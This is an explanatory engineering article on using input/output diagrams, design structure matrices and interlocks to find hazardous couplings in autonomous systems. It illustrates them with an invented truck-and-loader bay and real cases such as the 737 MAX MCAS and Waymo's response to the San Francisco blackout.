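# Input/output diagrams and explicit interlocks in safety-critical autonomous systems

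## What the diagrams and interlocks are for

An input/output diagram is a drawing or table that shows what each part of a system receives, what it sends, and to which other parts. An interlock is a device or rule that prevents or stops an action unless a stated condition holds. One example is the switch that keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. Engineers use the two together on driverless vehicles, robots, drones and automated laboratories. The diagram helps them find dangerous interactions between parts before the system goes into service. They design out the ones they can and use interlocks to block the rest.

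Each part on an input/output diagram is a component, which can be a machine, a software function, a person or the surroundings.

### What changes without an operator

*Body of Knowledge definitions*, from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, defines an autonomous system as one that can operate independently of human control. Because that definition, taken literally, would cover a kettle that switches itself off, the Centre calls the kettle "automatic" and generally reserves "autonomous" for systems that work in an open environment, choose among a very large range of options, or act under considerable uncertainty.

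The safety of an autonomous system depends in large part on how open its environment is. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway have run without drivers for years, and *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) counts such railways among the successes. But barriers keep people off the tracks, and a signalling system controls the traffic. A driverless car on a public road has neither protection. A human driving from York to London also settles countless details that nobody wrote down, and in an autonomous system the machine has to settle them.

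Designers of older systems often left unusual cases to the operator. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) points out that no operator is available during autonomous operation, so the system itself has to deal safely with situations that nobody anticipated. A lorry driver who waits for an approaching forklift performs a safety function that probably appears in no specification. Removing the operator eliminates these interventions as well as the operator's mistakes. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that operators have often averted accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure, and that the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, happened because operators followed their training.

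Automation often moves the human further away without removing them from the system. On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally requests a confirmation check from a remote human before it proceeds. One request does little harm, but that day many cars made requests at once and the checks became a bottleneck. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed responses added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some robotaxis were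 blocking others, a problem that is hard to resolve if each vehicle is treated as independent of the rest.

### Hazard, safe state, hazard analysis

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some foreseeable circumstances. It is distinct from both the harm itself and the fault that sets off the chain of events. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for a method of safety analysis, uses a nuclear power plant to explain the difference between hazard and harm. The hazard is a release of radioactive material, because the plant's engineers can control it. Whether the release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which they can't control.

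The second distinction is between a hazard and its causes. Leveson and Thomas class brake failure as a possible cause of a hazard. The hazard is that the vehicle comes too close to an obstacle. An analyst who starts from brake failure will look for broken brakes and may never consider a working brake that received no command. Not every dangerous state is a hazard, either. An aircraft in flight could crash, but it is built to fly, so "in flight" is not a useful description of something to prevent.

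Definitions of a hazard differ on how bad the circumstances may be. Leveson and Thomas count a state as a hazard if it would lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy counts it as one if it can develop into an accident through "a sequence of normal events and actions". "Foreseeable" circumstances fall somewhere between the two, and in practice a team has to argue about which ones qualify.

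A safe state is one in which the risk, meaning the probability of harm combined with its severity, is acceptable in the present circumstances. A stopped system can still be unsafe. Hawkins and colleagues analyse a robot that finds an object on its planned path, and they record a possible obstruction hazard even for the option "stop and wait". In their example of a car at a roundabout, if the software detects a cyclist who is not there and the car stops, the vehicle behind may run into it. The safe state for train doors also depends on the circumstances. They must stay shut unless the train is standing at a platform, but in an emergency evacuation they must open anywhere.

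Hazard analysis identifies hazards, and the ways a system could reach them, before an accident reveals them. In failure modes and effects analysis, one of the older techniques, analysts examine components one at a time to determine how each could fail and what would follow. This works well when accidents begin with a component failing.

### When every component works as specified

In October 1981 Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, described two computer incidents in a newsletter that the Institution of Chemical Engineers now keeps online as *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*. In the first, a microprocessor on an ICI plant was supposed to switch off all its output signals if a power failure lasted more than 20 seconds. Instead it opened all the valves and restarted all the pumps. The remedy was to change the microprocessor. An accident that starts when a component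 does not do what its specification requires is a component-failure accident.

The second incident happened at another company, in a batch reactor, a vessel that makes a chemical one load at a time. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that took heat out of the reaction. The programmers had set the computer to respond to a fault anywhere on the plant by leaving every controlled variable as it was and sounding an alarm.

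The reactor had just received its catalyst, and the computer had begun to increase the cooling water flow, when a signal indicated that the oil in a gearbox was low. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, so the water flow stayed low. The operators investigated and found that the oil level was normal and the signal false, but by then the reactor had overheated. The relief valve lifted and released the contents into the atmosphere.

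This reactor has become a standard example of an interaction accident, in which components together cause harm although each works as specified. Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* retold the story and concluded that no components had failed and that more reliable ones would not have prevented the loss. That conclusion looks too strong because the signal was false, which the paper omits. Something in the chain between the gearbox and the computer had a fault, and a better sensor would have prevented the release that day.

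It would not have made the plant safe, though. If the oil had really run low at that moment, the computer would have held the water at the same low flow, and the operators would have gone to look at the same gearbox. The hazard came from applying a general rule for faults to a reaction that needed more cooling every minute, and the false signal only exposed it. The reactor is therefore a mixed case, but it still illustrates why checking components one at a time is not enough.

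Leveson and Thomas give a purer example with lower stakes. A car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. Customers drove the cars onto ferries and switched off their engines. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars as designed, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

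Whether something counts as a failure depends on its specification. Leveson's example in *Engineering a Safer World* is a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. Nobody would say that the brakes failed, because they were never meant to stop a car in that distance. By the same reasoning, the reactor's computer did not fail, because it did exactly what its programmers had required. This also makes the two kinds of accident hard to count, since what looks like a malfunction is correct behaviour if a badly written requirement calls for it. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, holds that losses from components working as designed are increasing in number and importance. That is plausible, given how much software now sits between sensors and machinery, but any figure would depend heavily on who classified the accidents.

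An engineer can establish a single valve's reliability, which is the probability that the valve will meet its specification over a given time and under given conditions. But Leveson considers it meaningless to call the valve safe without reference to the plant around it.

The team that did a hazard study of the plant did not catch the reactor problem because its members treated the computer as a black box. Kletz advised asking precisely what the computer will do for every possible deviation (more flow, less flow, loss of power, loss of an input signal) and what the consequences will be. Where the consequences are hazardous, he advised considering different instructions or an independent back-up. This is close to a procedure for using a diagram and an interlock together.

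Chen and Motet (2009), in *Modeling System Safety Requirements Using Input/Output Constraint Meta-Automata*, later described the reactor's computer this way, with one input, the low-oil signal, and three outputs: open the catalyst flow, open the water flow, and sound the alarm. The short list makes the dangerous sequence easy to see. The catalyst flow opens, the low-oil signal arrives, the alarm sounds, and the sequence ends without the water flow opening. The missing safety rule is that the computer must open the water flow after it opens the catalyst flow. In the real case some water was already flowing, so a working rule would have to state how much is enough. An interlock could enforce this rule by keeping the catalyst valve shut until the cooling flow reaches that level.

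The rule that froze the controls was presumably also meant as protection. Kletz concluded that blanket instructions of the form "when a fault develops, do this" are dangerous, whether given to people or computers, because the right response during start-up may be wrong later in the batch. An interlock is also such an instruction and needs the same scrutiny.

### Where the two tools come from

Railways gave engineers their first long experience with interlocks. Before interlocking, a signalman worked the signals and the points (the movable rails that send a train one way or the other) with separate levers, and could signal a train to proceed when the points were set the wrong way. Mechanical interlocking, first used in 1843 at Bricklayers Arms Junction in London, linked the levers so that moving one blocked any other that would conflict with it. By 1873 the London and North Western Railway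 alone had about 13,000 interlocked levers. Relays and later software replaced the mechanical linkages, but a signal still cannot tell a train to proceed until the route is set and locked. Factories apply the same idea to machine guards. A press will not run while its guard is open, and opening the gate to a robot's enclosure cuts the robot's power.

Input/output diagrams come from the engineer's block diagram, which shows each part of a machine as a box and uses lines for what passes between the boxes. Among the many related types, a piping and instrumentation diagram follows the actual pipes of a chemical plant, while the control structure that Leveson and Thomas recommend shows commands and feedback whether or not a wire corresponds to them. The ideas behind the control structure developed after the Second World War, and engineers first applied them to the missile and early-warning systems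 of the 1950s and 1960s. No single standard defines what an input/output diagram looks like, so two competent teams can draw the same vehicle differently, and a reader first has to find out what the lines mean in each diagram.

### A constructed example: the truck and the loader

The following example is invented. A driverless truck backs into a loading bay at a warehouse. Once it has parked, a robot loader, in effect a driverless forklift, drives across the bay and into the trailer to fetch the pallets. Nobody needs to be in the bay during a normal delivery, but people can walk in. The system has eight components.

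| Component | What it is |
|---|---|
| Positioning | Software on the truck that estimates where the truck is and how fast it is moving |
| Route planner | Software on the truck that chooses its path and speed |
| Emergency braking | A separate function on the truck that demands braking when something is too close |
| Brake | The hardware that slows the truck and holds it still |
| Person detector | Cameras and software that report whether anyone is in the bay |
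| Bay controller | The warehouse's computer, which coordinates the truck's arrival and the loader's entry |
| Loader | The robot that drives into the trailer |
| Remote operator | A person elsewhere who watches over a data link and can step in |

The main hazard is that the truck moves while the loader is entering or leaving the trailer, or while a person is behind it. In an ordinary bay, the driver and a dock worker prevent this by looking and calling out to each other. Here, components have to exchange this information, and they may well come from different companies that have each tested their own product and found it sound.

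A robot that is safe on its own can still take part in unsafe behaviour when it interacts with other systems, as the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Controlling interactions with other systems* warns. There is less guidance on these interactions than on single machines. Hawkins and colleagues cover how one autonomous system interacts with others around it, but not the additional problems that arise when several autonomous systems collaborate, as a truck and a loader do when they share a bay.

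Even in this small system, the safe state depends on the situation. While the loader is inside the trailer, the truck should stand still with its brake on. But if the truck has already rolled back and pinned someone against the dock, leaving the brake on keeps that person trapped.

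## The input/output diagram

Before drawing an input/output diagram, a team has to agree on what its boxes and lines mean. Zeller and Höfig (2016), in *INSiDER*, give a definition compact enough to start from. They work at Siemens and wanted to keep a system's design consistent with its safety analysis, so they needed a definition that a program could check. Their system model has three parts:

- a set of components, C;
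- a set of ports, P. A port is a place where something enters or leaves a component. Each port belongs to one component and is either an input port or an output port;
- a set of directed links, CON, each running from an output port to an input port. In symbols, CON ⊆ P(out) × P(in), where P(out) contains all the output ports and P(in) all the input ports.

The paper's example has three components, three input ports, four output ports and only two links, which run from the first component to the second and third. That leaves one input and two outputs unlinked. The definition allows this, but a diagram meant for safety work needs to explain every unlinked port, because either the flow crosses the system's boundary or someone has forgotten something.

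Zeller and Höfig call their links communication links, which suits computers. A truck also pushes things, gets hot and carries pallets, so each link needs a type as well. Engineering designers commonly use three types: signal, energy and material. A signal is information, such as a command or a measurement. Energy covers electricity, heat and force. Material is anything with mass that moves from one component to another, such as a pallet or cooling water. Some links don't fit neatly into these types. For example, a brake that holds a parked truck exerts a force but transfers no energy, because nothing moves, and the force is classed as energy only because neither of the other types fits better. The types still help engineers notice missing links, since a list that shows only signals leaving a forklift is probably incomplete.

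It also helps to record how a flow travels. *Interface Management for a NASA Flight Project using Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Vipavetz, Price and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides from NASA's Langley Research Center, describes an interface as having a source, a destination and some means of interaction. "Truck parked" is the same signal over a cable or a radio link, but the radio link can drop out when a steel door closes.

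The definition allows one output to feed several inputs and several outputs to feed one input, but it does not specify what happens when two conflicting commands arrive together. A link also does not show how strong a flow is or when it occurs unless someone writes that beside it.

### The same content as a table

Everything in such a drawing also fits in a square table, which engineers call a design structure matrix (DSM). DSMweb's introduction, *Reading a DSM*, places the components along the diagonal, with each component's outputs in its row and its inputs in its column. In the site's six-element example, row 2 shows that element 2 sends something to elements 3 and 4, and column 5 shows that element 5 receives something from elements 1, 3 and 4.

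NASA's 1995 *Systems Engineering Handbook* calls the same table an N² chart, because N functions make an N × N grid. An output leaves its box horizontally and enters the next box vertically, so flows run clockwise around the grid.

Many engineers use the opposite convention, with inputs in the rows and outputs in the columns. Each version is the transpose of the other, and they hold the same information, as DSMweb points out. But a reader who assumes the wrong convention will read every flow backwards. In the loading bay, the loader would appear to give the bay controller permission to enter the trailer.

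A drawing is better for following a chain or a loop by eye, but the table has a square for every ordered pair of components. Each of n components could send something to each of the others, and the flow from A to B is separate from the flow from B to A, so there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs. The eight components of the truck and the loader give 8 × 7 = 56 pairs.

In NASA's handbook, an empty square means that two functions have no interface, but the square for a pair that nobody has considered yet is also empty. Conference slides on the website of NDIA, an American defence-industry association, instead call for a dash or an X wherever there is no interface. This convention is better because any square that is still empty then marks unfinished work.

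### Drawing the truck and the loader

The team starts the diagram by drawing the boundary between what it can change and what it has to accept. In the loading bay, it can change the truck's software, the detector's cameras, the bay controller's program and the remote operator's instructions, but it can't change the people who walk in.

Next, the team draws the whole system as one box. NASA's *FRDL*, the specification of a notation called the Functional Reasoning Design Language, begins this way, with a single function surrounded by the outside functions that interact with it. For the bay, the box might be labeled "move pallets from truck to warehouse". Pallets and electricity go in. Pallets, heat and noise come out, and people can wander in and out. Even this simple drawing gives the team a list to check the later detail against, since whatever enters or leaves the whole has to enter or leave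 one of the parts.

Then the team splits the box. How finely to split it is a matter of judgement, but a reasonable rule is to separate two things if they can fail separately, or send conflicting commands, in a way that matters. The truck becomes four boxes here because its route planner and its emergency braking can issue different commands to the same brake. The loader is at least as complicated inside, but it stays one box because the warehouse buys it as a single unit and cannot inspect its internals. The drawback of splitting is that it adds ordered pairs of components. Going from eight components to nine adds 16.

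After that the team lists each box's inputs and outputs, one box at a time, ignoring the others. The team does this before drawing any lines between boxes, because people who start with the lines tend to draw the ones they already have in mind. Once the lists are complete, the team matches them, looking for a source for every input and a receiver for every output.

Matching the lists for the truck and the loader leaves several inputs and outputs unmatched. The route planner sends a drive command, but none of the eight components is a motor. Seven of the eight are machines or software that need electricity, but nothing on the list supplies it. Positioning and the person detector receive nothing from the other components, although both depend on sensing their surroundings.

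The last step is to add boxes for the surroundings and the people. This example needs only two. "Truck and bay" stands for the motor, wheels, trailer and battery, as well as the dock, the floor and the warehouse's electricity supply. "People in the bay" stands for anyone who walks in. A team designing the truck itself would give the motor its own box.

*Defining a Modelling Language to Support Functional Hazard Assessment* (Hulse, Mbaye and Irshad, 2024), which introduced FRDL, treats a firefighting drone in the same way. Its first diagram has one box for the drone's task of surveying and fighting the fire, and others for supplying and maintaining the drone, for communicating with it, and for the spread of the fire.

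The table below shows the eight components, with outputs along the rows and inputs down the columns. A dash means the team considered the pair and found no direct flow.

| From ↓ To → | Positioning | Route planner | Emergency braking | Brake | Person detector | Bay controller | Loader | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Positioning** | ■ | position and speed | speed | – | – | "truck parked" | – | position |
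| **Route planner** | – | ■ | – | braking command | – | – | – | – |
| **Emergency braking** | – | – | ■ | braking demand | – | – | – | – |
| **Brake** | – | brake on or off | – | ■ | – | – | – | – |
| **Person detector** | – | – | – | – | ■ | person present or bay clear | – | camera picture |
| **Bay controller** | – | permission to move | – | – | – | ■ | permission to enter trailer | status |
| **Loader** | – | – | – | – | – | loader's position | ■ | – |
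| **Remote operator** | – | stop or resume | – | – | – | confirmation | – | ■ |

Fifteen of the 56 squares hold a flow, and the other 41 hold a dash. The brake's column has two entries, one from the route planner and one from emergency braking. The bay controller's column has four, none from the brake. So the controller receives a message that the truck has stopped in the right place, but no confirmation that the brake is on.

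All 15 flows are signals. The physical side of the system appears only after the team adds the two outside boxes. A second table lists their main flows.

| From | To | Flow | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck and bay | Positioning | turning of the wheels, view of the dock | signal |
| Truck and bay | Emergency braking | echoes from nearby objects | signal |
| People in the bay | Person detector | their image on the cameras | signal |
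| Truck and bay | All components except the remote operator | electricity | energy |
| Route planner | Truck and bay | drive command to the motor | signal |
| Brake | Truck and bay | braking force on the wheels | energy |
| Truck and bay | Loader | full pallets | material |
| Loader | Truck and bay | pallets set down on the dock | material |

A diagram with ten boxes has 90 ordered pairs to consider, which a small team can do in an afternoon. A system of 50 components has 2,450, so large projects draw diagrams at several levels, each showing the inside of one box from the level above.

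### Similar-looking diagrams

Boxes and arrows also appear in other engineering diagrams, and in some of them an arrow means something else entirely.

A flowchart shows the order in which things happen. The functional flow block diagram in NASA's handbook is one example. It shows the sequence of functions but not how long each one lasts, which may be a fraction of a second or many weeks. For a delivery, the boxes would be: truck reverses in, truck parks, loader enters, loader leaves, truck departs. This sequence is correct, but it does not show how the information that the truck has parked reaches the loader's controls.

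The arrows can also mislead anyone using the chart to trace a fault, because they suggest that a fault affects only later steps. In the FRDL specification, NASA gives the counterexample of a water system with a clogged outlet. The outlet comes last in the sequence, but the blockage can fill the upstream tanks and burst the pipes. Similarly, a loader that breaks down inside a trailer delays the next truck's arrival.

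A containment tree shows only which parts belong to which whole, so it is a good index to a set of input/output diagrams but a poor substitute for them. The truck would sit at the top of a branch, with positioning, route planner, emergency braking and brake underneath. Hulse and colleagues consider such a tree no different from a hierarchical list, because it shows no interactions. Taken literally, the tree also implies that when a part fails the whole fails, which is wrong wherever one part can cover for another, as emergency braking is meant to do when the route planner makes a mistake.

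The control structure that Leveson and Thomas recommend is closer to an input/output diagram. Its boxes are controllers and the processes they control, with commands running down and feedback running up. Most of the entries in the bay's first table could be transferred directly to a control structure, and the vertical arrangement would also show which component has authority over which. NASA objects that the physical side tends to be reduced to one "controlled process", even when hazardous interactions occur inside it. In the bay, that could put the trailer, the brake and the loader's wheels into a single box. This is a fair criticism of the generic loop that NASA draws for comparison, which has one controller above one process. It applies less to the method itself, because Leveson and Thomas also allow inputs and outputs that are neither commands nor feedback, and analysts can split a process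 if they choose.

In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), each box is an activity that can have six kinds of connection instead of two: input, output, precondition, resource, time constraint and control. The output of one activity can serve as any of the other five for the next activity. For the activity "fetch a pallet", the input might be the order to start, and the precondition might be that the truck has stopped. The loader's battery charge would be a resource, the departure time a time constraint, and the warehouse's speed limit a control.

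An input/output diagram would treat all five as inputs and lose a useful distinction, because a missing order only delays the work, while a missing precondition can make it dangerous. FRAM is mainly a tool for studying how ordinary variations in several activities combine to cause problems. Hulse and colleagues find it more flexible than other methods for behaviour that unfolds over time, but judge both FRAM and the control-structure approach less rigorous in treating the physics than diagrams of energy, material and signals.

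### Flows as nodes in FRDL

FRDL comes out of that tradition of energy, material and signal diagrams, and out of dissatisfaction with it. Hulse and colleagues argue that the arrows in such diagrams "conflate 'what' with 'when' and 'how'". An arrow from a battery to a bulb may mean that electricity passes between them, that the battery acts first, or that a change in the battery causes a change in the bulb. In normal operation all three are true, so nobody notices the ambiguity. If the bulb short-circuits, the light goes out, as the arrow would suggest, but the short also draws a heavy current from the supply, an effect in the opposite direction to the arrow.

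NASA's specification gives a larger example, a circuit that takes in electricity, stores some of it, regulates it and passes it on. If the storage develops a short, an analyst using the usual diagram would conclude that the output will weaken. The diagram doesn't show that the excessive current could also damage the source and the wiring upstream.

FRDL deals with this by making each flow a node, drawn as a separate, named shape. Boxes, which FRDL calls blocks, connect only to flows, and flows connect only to blocks, so the diagram is a bipartite graph. A block may be a function (what the system does), an action (a step in operating it) or a component (here, a physical part).

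Three kinds of arrow join the nodes.

- A connection shows that a flow is shared by the blocks attached to it. It identifies a means by which they could affect one another, but does not assert that they do.
- An activation shows that a condition in one block causes a condition in another, for example that finishing one step starts the next.
- A propagation combines the two. It shows the route and also the condition that sends a change along it.

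A propagation arrow normally points one way, and the analyst marks any effect in the reverse direction with an "(r)". An arrow from the battery to the bulb could carry the labels "voltage supplied" and "current drawn (r)". For exchanges with no main direction, such as radio traffic among several vehicles, FRDL has a two-headed arrow with a separate label for each effect. NASA advises using this arrow sparingly because the labels clutter the page.

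Small tags on a block record when its behaviour starts, how often it updates and when it ends. NASA illustrates why timing matters with an ordinary diagram of dough entering an oven and bread leaving it, which could describe either a baker with a single loaf or a factory with a conveyor. If the oven fails, the baker has an unbaked loaf, but in the factory dough may also pile up at the entrance. The boxes and arrows are the same in both cases, so the analyst needs timing information to know which consequences to expect.

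The other reason to draw flows as nodes is that more than two blocks may share a flow. NASA compares two drawings of the same system of four functions. The drawing has three flows when they are nodes and nine when they are arrows, because an arrow can join only two functions and some flows have to appear several times. In the arrow version, one function has five arrows leaving it instead of two connections. A reader also can't easily tell whether two arrows with the same label are the same flow or separate copies.

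The bay has this ambiguity. Positioning sends the truck's position or speed to four other components, shown in four squares of the table, and these could be treated as four flows or one. If the estimate is wrong, all four receivers get wrong information at the same moment, which suggests one flow. But the remote operator's copy travels over a data link and may be several seconds old, so the four copies can also disagree. FRDL has a type of flow for this, the MultiFlow, which is one node containing a separate version for each block that uses it.

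Plain ports and links can also represent a reverse effect, as long as someone draws a second link going back. NASA accepts that a standard block diagram in SysML, a widely used modelling language for engineers, reproduces the structure of its own example fairly well. FRDL's advantage is therefore more practical than fundamental. The analyst writes the reverse effect on an existing arrow, which is easier to remember than adding a second link.

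Hulse and colleagues concede that an FRDL diagram also takes more effort to set up, and in 2024 they had not yet measured whether designers who use it find more hazards. In *The Functional Reasoning Design Language (FRDL)*, Hulse, Mbaye and Irshad (2025) applied it to an autonomous rover and reported an improvement over an older procedure. For ten boxes in a loading bay, a plain table with a few notes about reverse effects is probably enough. Drawing flows as nodes starts to be worth the effort once a dozen components share the same radio channel or battery.

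### Heat, vibration and a push

The definition is hardest to apply to effects that nobody designed. When the loader drives into the trailer and stops, its tyres push the trailer's floor away from the dock. They push it in the same direction when the loader accelerates backwards to leave. The brake has to resist both pushes, but an engineer listing the loader's outputs would write down pallets and messages and leave the pushes out.

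A port is any place where something enters or leaves a component, whether or not anyone intended it, so the definition covers the loader's shove. The loader has an output of type energy that goes to "truck and bay", and the brake has a matching input from there. The diagram can show the effect once someone has thought of it.

This is why flows are kept separate from couplings. Two components are coupled when the behaviour of one changes the behaviour of the other, whether or not anyone intended it. A coupling can exist in the bay without a corresponding flow on the diagram, because a person has to add each flow.

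Even people who design notations for this purpose leave flows out of their diagrams. In NASA's circuit example, heat leaves the system only from the function that converts electricity into heat. While tracing the causes of a short, the specification notes that the regulating function could also heat up, and that heat probably flows between functions that sit close together and could cause similar faults throughout the system. The diagram doesn't show these flows, and NASA leaves adding them as an exercise for the reader.

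An effect can also pass between components that have no intended connection. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) gives the example of electrical substations that serve separate regions and are supposed to operate independently. When one shuts down, its load shifts to its neighbours, which then overload and fail. A diagram of the intended flows would show the substations as unrelated.

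Other effects do not look like flows. If the loader stops between a camera and a person, for example, the person detector reports a clear bay even though the loader has sent it nothing. An analyst could draw a link labelled "obstruction", though that is a strange name for something that passes between components. FRDL handles this case more naturally by treating the view across the bay as a flow that the person, the loader and the detector all share, and that the loader changes by blocking it.

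A team can also draw too much. Every machine in the bay gives off some heat, makes some noise and shakes the floor a little. If all of that counted, nearly all 90 squares would be filled and the table would be useless. The sensible threshold is whether an effect could change another component's behaviour in foreseeable circumstances. Heat from the bay controller's computer does not matter to a truck three metres away, but it may matter to a camera's electronics in the same sealed cabinet.

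One way to look for such effects is to start from what the components share instead of what they send. Two components may share a floor, a cabinet, a power supply, a radio band or a line of sight. For each shared thing, the team asks what every component does to it and what would happen if one of them did much more of it than usual. Asking this about the trailer floor would reveal the loader's push. It would also reveal vibration, since a heavy machine rolling over the floor shakes the truck, and positioning may then report movement while the wheels are still. The air and the ground also belong on the diagram. Vipavetz and colleagues list "environmental" as one of three common types of interface, beside functional and physical.

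Automation can make this problem worse. Zeller and Höfig describe a program that keeps the safety analysis synchronised with the design. If the design has a link that the analysis lacks, the program adds it to the analysis. If the analysis has a failure path that matches no link in the design, the program deletes the path. Usually this only removes paths that a design change has made obsolete. But if a safety engineer has worked out that heat can spread from one cabinet to the next, and has recorded this only in the safety analysis, the next synchronisation will delete the entry. Engineers therefore have to include unintended effects in the design diagram itself.

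The first version of an input/output diagram usually misses some flows. NASA's *Intro to Hazard Analysis with the Functional Reasoning Design Language (FRDL)* warns that a diagram may lack the flows needed to carry an effect from one function to the next, in which case the analyst has to update it.

In the bay's first table, the square from the loader to the brake holds a dash, which means that the loader does not affect the brake directly. The dash is still correct after the discovery of the push, because the push reaches the brake through the trailer. The dash does not rule out indirect effects like this one.

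## Hazardous couplings and how to find them on the diagram

A hazardous coupling is one through which components can bring about a hazard, even if each works as specified. For example, the loader's push on the trailer is harmless on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it might slide the truck away from the dock while the loader is inside. The definition also covers couplings that spread the effects of a fault.

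Most couplings are harmless, and many are the reason for building the system. The bay controller, for example, is useful only if it changes what the loader does. An analyst therefore looks for couplings that can lead to a hazard, and a few patterns on the diagram are good places to start.

### One source, several receivers

An output with several links leaving it is the easiest pattern to see. In the square table, the same flow appears in several squares of one row. An error at the source reaches every receiver, and comparing the receivers does not reveal the error because they all share it.

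Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner involved a source of this kind. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if that angle becomes too large. A software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), pushed the nose down at high angles by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that MCAS relied on one sensor and was activated by erroneous data from it. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

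The sensor fed other systems besides MCAS. The FAA found that the crews could not effectively manage the stabilizer's movement and the "multiple flight deck effects" of the sensor's failure. According to the airline captain Chesley Sullenberger, quoted in *Statement of Michael Stumo* (Stumo, 2020), testimony to the US Senate, the sensors also feed the airspeed and altitude displays. The failure therefore made the control column shake, falsely warning that the aircraft was too slow, while a loud clacking noise falsely warned that it was too fast. An input/output diagram that included the pilots as a component would show several instruments feeding them, all linked back to one sensor.

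These accidents involved a sensor failure as well as a hazardous interaction. On the Lion Air aircraft, an earlier repair had left the replacement sensor miscalibrated, and nobody detected it. But designers have to expect sensors to fail sometimes, and a single wrong reading could both move the stabilizer and confuse the pilots who had to correct the movement.

Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors, and MCAS stops acting if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The comparison can't identify which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't need to, because MCAS stops in either case. It would still miss an error that affected both sensors equally.

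### Loops

A loop is a chain of links that leads back to the component where it started. Control depends on loops because a controller needs feedback on the results of its commands, so a loop on a diagram is not necessarily hazardous. It becomes hazardous when a correction increases the error it was meant to reduce.

The 737 MAX also had such a loop. Pilots could counter MCAS with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. If the sensor still indicated a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later, and the pilot's next correction reset it again. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. According to the FAA, repeated commands could move the stabilizer so far that the crew could not compensate with the control column alone. The revised software allows one activation per high-angle event and limits how far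 MCAS can move the stabilizer.

An engineer who looked only at the link from the trim switch to MCAS might well have approved it, since resetting MCAS after the pilot takes over sounds reasonable. Tracing the loop a second time reveals the danger.

The loading bay could contain a similar loop. The loader enters the trailer and shakes it. Positioning reports the shaking as movement, so the bay controller withdraws the loader's permission to be there. The loader then accelerates backwards to leave, which pushes the trailer away from the dock, so the truck may now actually be moving.

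### Shared resources, timing and missing paths

Two components with no link between them can still depend on the same thing. The University of York guidance *Controlling interactions with other systems* describes a quarry where every driverless hauler depends on the wireless network for its commands. A diagram that shows a separate link from the control system to each hauler hides this shared dependency unless the network has its own box. In the bay, the person detector and the bay controller both run on the warehouse's electricity, so one power cut disables both the detector and the controller that should register the loss of its signal.

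A shared resource can couple components even when it is working. In San Francisco, Waymo taxis that requested confirmation checks delayed one another by joining the same queue, although the remote staff kept answering.

Couplings that depend on timing or operating mode are harder to see, because an ordinary diagram shows all the links at once, even those that are never active together. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, in *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, studied what happens at the same quarry when a person takes over one hauler with a handheld remote control. The hauler has to leave the fleet control system and then connect to the handheld unit. If it leaves too early, neither controller controls it, and in the worst case no emergency stop button is connected to it. If it connects too early, two controllers command it at once.

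The team compared two designs for the handover. In one, the handheld unit sends its request to the fleet control system, and in the other it sends the request directly to the hauler. Both designs left a possible gap between controllers. The simple diagrams did not show the order of the messages, so the team redrew them as sequence diagrams, in which time runs down the page.

The remaining pattern is a physical path that the signal diagram leaves out. The loader's push is one example, and the review of the 737 MAX found another. Some wiring in the systems that move the stabilizer did not comply with the FAA's rules on separating wires, and Boeing had to move wires apart or route new ones in several areas. A signal diagram shows two wires as separate links even if they lie side by side in the aircraft, where damage at one point could affect both. A team can look for such paths by comparing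 the signal diagram with drawings of the physical layout, such as the wiring routes or the floor plan.

These patterns overlap. The quarry's network, for instance, is a shared channel that can also delay messages. The patterns serve only as a checklist, so it doesn't matter which one a coupling is assigned to.

### Six questions for every link

Patterns help with the couplings that a trained eye can pick out. A slower search takes each link in turn and asks what would follow if its flow were:

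- absent, so that nothing arrives when it should;
- unwanted, so that something arrives when nothing should;
- wrong, with an incorrect value or content;
- early, either by the clock or relative to some other event;
- late, in the same two senses;
- too long, so that it continues after it should have stopped.

The idea comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured form of team brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. A HAZOP team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to the way a plant is meant to work. Kletz's questions about the reactor's computer followed the same approach. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) uses SHARD, an adaptation for computer-based systems with five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. The list above also includes "too long", which matters for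 any permission or command that stays in force until something cancels it.

For each deviation, the analyst works out what the receiving component would do, assuming it follows its specification. If the component's outputs change, the analyst follows each changed output to the next receiver, and continues until the trace reaches a hazard or the effect dies out. If it reaches a hazard, the analyst looks upstream for what could cause the original deviation. The 15 links in the bay's first table produce 90 questions, and the flows to and from the surroundings add more. Many of the answers will be uninteresting, such as "the loader waits".

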